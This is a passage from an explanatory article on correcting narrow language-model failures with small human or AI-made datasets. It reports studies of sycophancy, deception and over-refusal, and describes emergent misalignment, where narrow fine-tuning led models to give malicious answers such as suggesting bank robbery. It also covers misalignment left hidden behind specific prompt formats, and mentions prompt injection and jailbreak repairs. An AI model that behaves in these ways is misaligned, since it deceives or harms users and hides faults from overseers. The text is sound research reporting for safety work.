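F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), so it treats a wrongly refused request as about as bad as a dangerous answer. By this measure, the model trained with rule-based rewards clearly beat the one trained on human ratings, but its lead over the model with no safety data is within the margin of error. A developer who cares more about dangerous answers might prefer the human ratings. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, three automatic graders found disallowed content in 4% to 5% of the rule-based model's answers, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for the model trained on human ratings.

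Mu and colleagues also cut the human-rated set to 518 answers, to match the amount of human data in the rule-based run. In this test, which used smaller models, the policy trained on those ratings refused 28% of safe requests, compared with 6% for the one trained with rule-based rewards. The two policies were about equally safe. (These figures follow the paper's text, because its table of raw results seems to have two column headings swapped.) The researchers treat the comparison as a rough estimate because different people labelled the two sets. It still suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for checking an AI judge than for training a reward model directly.

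Another run added the rules to the reward model that had already learned from all the human safety ratings. Wrongful refusals fell from 25% to 8%, and the F1 score rose from 85.7 to 93.9. But the rules scored 94.1 without those ratings, so the combination beat human feedback alone but did no better than the cheaper method. No run used a judge with untuned prompts, so the contribution of the 518 labels was not measured.

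The method suits behaviour that breaks down into yes/no questions. OpenAI suggests leaving harder qualities, such as the coherence of an essay, to human preference labels. It also warns that handing safety checks to a model reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

OpenAI's next well-documented repair dealt with a failure much harder to reduce to rules. On 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users who had psychosis or mania, were at risk of suicide, or had become emotionally dependent on the model.

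OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 500 messages would have about a 5% chance of containing even one, so a targeted search is the only practical way to find them. Because these cases are so rare, even an accurate detector will flag many harmless conversations.

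More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised OpenAI on its approach. The company defined good and bad behaviour in detailed guides, had outside experts review them, and trained the model further. It has not said how many of the clinicians' answers went into training or how much AI-generated data it added.

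Three kinds of measurement support the claim that the model improved, and they use different baselines.

| Area | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in undesired answers in live traffic, from August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, from GPT-4o | Answers passing OpenAI's automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
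| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The headline reduction of 65% to 80% is OpenAI's own estimate. The clinicians' review of more than 1,800 answers is more independent evidence, but it compared the new model with GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may have come from the original GPT-5, before the October update. No published figure shows how the clinicians rated the update alone.

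Language models graded the automated tests. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Such tests can show that old failures have become rarer, but they leave out most conversations that the August model already handled well, where a new failure would appear.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If each answer has one right verdict and clinicians make independent mistakes, two clinicians who are each right with probability a will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². The observed agreement then implies that each is right 82% to 87% of the time. An automated score of 92% measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guides. Individual clinicians would dispute some of the verdicts behind that score, so it should not be read as near-perfect care.

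After the update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. This may be the most lasting result of the clinicians' work, because later models have to pass the tests even if OpenAI discards the training data.

### Does the narrow part have to be human?

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do most of this repair work. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and social bias. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the data and code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tried again after seeing the score.

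The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed, much as Ye and Benton did with their expert's scores. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark data, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

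The agents reduced all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most training sets were small, with the median for each failure ranging from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For a given failure, methods that used more data generally did no better.

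For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed an average of 20%. Comparing averages exaggerates the agents' advantage. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

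Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a written plan and never saw a result, while the agents could correct their mistakes and were judged on the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A second try might have fixed some of these ideas, since one benchmark that doesn't improve is enough to reduce the score to zero. But agents make retries cheap. At $4 an hour per agent, excluding GPUs, a full run costs about $960, less than the $1,200 the study spent on eight hours of a researcher's time.

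Another experiment gives better evidence on whether people and agents work well together. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people, so the experiment tested only the value of one more human suggestion.

The training method also mattered, not just the data. On sycophancy, when the researchers limited the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap with data the agents designed freely and 6% with public data. Allowing one more training objective, which pulls the model towards its own answers from a better setting, raised this to 18.7%, and with no restrictions the agents reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one model, but well-made examples may achieve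 little if the training method can't use them.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the 72% closed by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had spent 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures.

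For failures with good benchmarks, then, people probably don't need to write the training examples. They still chose the ten failures and the tests, and the choice of tests largely determined whether a repair was real. When agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed one gap by 2% and widened the other by 12%. Before accepting any benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers.

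Agents can take over part of that work too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts from a single example of a failure, which may itself come from an automated audit. The system proposes possible triggers for the failure, writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each, and holds out some kinds of request for testing. Its sycophancy data includes conversations in which the user is right to object, so that the model learns when to give way. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, the system cut the failure rate from 68% to 42% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by little more than two points for Llama 3.1 8B. Training Qwen on an existing public sycophancy dataset had made it worse on the researchers' own tests.

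*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they are least likely to catch, and models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks are safer to automate because they use a benchmark, rather than a person's impression, to determine whether a repair worked. That reply is strongest for benchmarks scored by fixed rules. In the open-ended audits, one Claude model designed the repair, another approved its code, and a third played the user and judged the answers, so the results would not reveal a blind spot that all three shared.

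Agents also need an existing benchmark to work from, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or very rare failures may not have one. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update it soon withdrew, so agents working from its existing tests would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

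## What a narrow correction does to the rest of the model

Suppose developers train a model on a thousand pairs that teach it to be candid about bad business plans, hoping it will also become candid about weak essays and risky investments. The same pairs could make it curt with someone who is grieving, and later training on an unrelated subject could bring the flattery back. Developers who use a small corrective dataset need to check whether the correction extends to forms of the failure that are missing from the data, whether it damages other behaviour, and whether it lasts through later training.

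All three depend on the fact that a model uses the same weights for everything. Let A be the loss on the corrective data and B the loss on some other behaviour. A small training step of size η on the corrective data changes B by about

change in B = −η × (∇A · ∇B)

A is the loss on the corrected behaviour, and B is the loss on another behaviour that has no examples in the corrective data. The gradient ∇A lists how much A rises when each weight rises slightly, and ∇B does the same for B. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small training step that lowers A also lowers B, so the correction spreads to the second behaviour. If it is negative, the step raises B, and the corrective data has no examples to counteract the rise. Later training can overwrite the correction in the same way.

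A small dataset also allows shortcuts, because many different changes to a model can fit a few hundred examples. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) trains models to refuse questions on a chosen topic. When the refusal always came directly after the question, the training loss fell below one millionth, but the models had only learned to suppress the answers superficially. Making the models sometimes begin an answer before refusing avoided this problem.

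### From bad code to bad advice

In the best-known case of narrow data having broad effects, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts and an automated grader that counted malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd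 ones.

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, cut it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 training steps.

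GPT-4o wrote the corrective answers too, so the experiment shows how little data a repair can take but doesn't test what human feedback adds. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. Their model had behaved well until shortly before the repair, and restoring a recent behaviour is probably easier than teaching a new one.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in fewer models than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They measured the effect as the difference from a model trained on secure code, which excludes damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Training on bad advice affects smaller models much more than training on insecure code does. *In-Training Defenses Against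 Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, and to 20–26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features. They adjusted the features that became more active after harmful training, one at a time, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to text by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models that had undergone harmful training.

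Their explanation is that pre-training text contains many kinds of character. Strengthening a feature for reckless or malicious characters lowers the training loss on bad advice by making that advice more likely, but the feature also influences answers on every other subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, or brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

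Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the whole model switches to an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 Chatbot Arena prompts was from the training data in the model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

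They also rewrote the same harmful content in another format, for instance turning medical questions into coding tasks, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice caused very similar internal changes, but the changes caused by insecure code were almost unrelated to the medical ones. Subtracting the insecure-code change from the medical model made that model worse. A shared persona feature may therefore explain the spread among datasets of similar form, but the feature may differ between forms. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on test prompts, which fits either account.

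The task in a correction's examples may matter as much as their subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. If corrections spread the same way, training a model on honest advice about cafés would improve its advice about medication more than its critique of a café's business plan.

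Their repairs did not follow this pattern, however. Good examples from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. This may again be because the models had only recently lost their good behaviour. A developer trying to establish a new behaviour should not assume it will spread as widely, and can test this with little effort by holding out whole tasks as well as whole subjects.

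### Repairs that leave something behind

A repaired model can pass the standard tests and still fail on prompts resembling the data that caused the original failure. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the eight standard test questions. But when they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400. Most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave none.

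Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Another experiment mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other food. The resulting model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

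Clean training after the bad data thus left far less of the bad behavior than dilution did, though the runs also used different amounts of data. Developers who combine human corrections with flawed AI labels therefore have a reason to test the trained model on prompts that closely resemble the cases the AI judge got wrong, because a general test could miss a failure that the model now shows only in those cases.

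In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repair lasts by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect, as if the repair had protected the model.

The apparent immunity came from a shortcut based on length, since the safe answers, written by GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared too. This shows why corrective examples should match the faulty ones in length, but it does not overturn OpenAI's result, which used a different model and different data. A second round of deliberately harmful data is also a harsher test than ordinary later training, which might weaken a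 correction more slowly or not at all.

### Over-refusal and lost skills

Corrections that teach a model to refuse are especially likely to spread too far, as OpenAI found when its safety ratings produced a model that refused every safe test request. Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to stop answering questions on certain topics, have measured the spread to neighbouring topics. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers asked 400 questions on neighbouring topics in ten wordings each, and 4.2% of the answers were refusals or broken text. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The training data included these 400 questions so that the model would keep answering them, and it might fail more often on questions left out of training.

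*RULE* (2025), another unlearning study, found that a model needs examples just outside the forbidden topic to learn where refusal should stop. Without them, it may refuse everything. The good business plans in a dataset about flattery serve the same purpose as those examples.

Training can also damage skills with no obvious connection to the new data. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tasks. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this decline.

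Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data also made some models refuse more requests that lacked details. The share they answered fell by 17.5% in Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma models, while Qwen models were largely unaffected. Answers also became shorter, by more than a third in Llama and Gemma models. The training sets contained 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 126,000 for preference training, so a correction of a few hundred examples should do less harm, but refusals and answer length are still worth checking.

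### Guards and their costs

Developers commonly guard against these side effects in four ways: they mix in general data, penalize movement away from the starting model, train for less time, and test for regressions. InstructGPT's developers, for example, mixed pre-training text into the reinforcement learning stage to limit the loss of older skills. In the formula above, general data adds its own gradient to each update, and this gradient grows as the older skills get worse.

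Kaczér and colleagues compared several guards while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four harmful datasets. The next table averages the results across the datasets. The third column shows how well the model still learned what the data taught. That behaviour was harmful in this test, but a high figure is a good sign for anyone who wants to train a correction.

| Guard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
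|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% general data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% general data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The penalty limited the spread but also nearly halved how much of the trained behaviour the model learned. In a separate test, the researchers redefined arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Accuracy on these problems was 30% to 38% after ordinary training and 0% to 1% after training with the penalty. A penalty can therefore block corrections that teach unusual behaviour. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

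To select general data, Kaczér and colleagues compared each example's loss under an aligned model with its average loss under several deliberately misaligned ones. They preferred examples with a large relative gap:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / loss under aligned model

They added a small constant to the denominator so that unusually low losses would not dominate the ranking. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers less coherent, so they filtered the refusals out. Most of the general data was synthetic. They ran each setting once, and GPT-4o mini graded the results.

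In the CapTrack experiments, mixing in general data from Tülu 3 in place of legal data helped with some skills and hurt others. The two studies' results may differ because Kaczér and colleagues selected data to prevent one broad change, while Thede and colleagues measured many separate skills. A general dataset may contain few examples of some of those skills, so developers who want to preserve multilingual skills, for example, would probably need to include multilingual data.

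Stopping training early is the simplest safeguard. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models about every five steps during runs of about 40 steps and found that misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, before any misalignment was detectable. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, the last checkpoint without misalignment kept 75% and 87%.

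A safeguard that works at first can also fail with more training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an earlier study's penalty on misalignment features stopped working in the second pass through the data, because the model learned the same behaviour in a different way. The paper's own method, which completely blocks the relevant internal directions, still worked after a second pass.

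None of these safeguards replaces regression tests, which compare the old and new models on behaviour that should not have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a suitable set of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. They tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets and found that models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could have quite different faults. An average can therefore stay the same while one behaviour improves and another gets worse.

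Their tests also track capability, coherence and refusals. Without these measures, a model that refused everything could look safer, and one that had become worse at every task could look misaligned. For most datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Developers can test a correction the same way, by training a second model on the same prompts with the original model's ordinary answers. Side effects that appear in both models probably come from the prompts or the extra training, and the rest probably come from the correction.

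### What carries over to preference training

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so their dataset sizes and percentages may not apply to preference labels. In DPO, features the two answers share, such as language or format, partly cancel out in the update, and the updates shrink as training goes on. This may explain why DPO caused an average capability loss of only about 2.5% in the CapTrack experiments, compared with about 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning also recovered some of the lost skills.

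Preference training and reinforcement learning can still have side effects. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model remained misaligned in some contexts after RLHF. In the CapTrack experiments, DPO made some models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by up to 7.1% in the Llama family.

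No published experiment with language models seems to compare a small human correction given alone with the same correction mixed into broad AI feedback. The closest result is from image generation, where *SAIL* (2026) starts with a little human data and then trains a model on preferences the model generates itself. When the researchers left human preferences out of the later training mix, performance dropped sharply in the second round. They attribute the drop to less varied images and increasingly inaccurate preference labels. This suggests that human data can stabilize training on AI feedback, but it does not show whether broad AI feedback protects a model from the side effects of a narrow human correction.

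A direct test would need at least three runs from the same starting model: one with 1,000 human-labelled pairs about a single failure, one with 100,000 general AI labels, and one with both. The human pairs would make up about 1% of the data in the combined run, so researchers would also have to vary how heavily those pairs are weighted. If the AI judge shares the failure, its labels would work against the correction while preserving the model's other behaviour.
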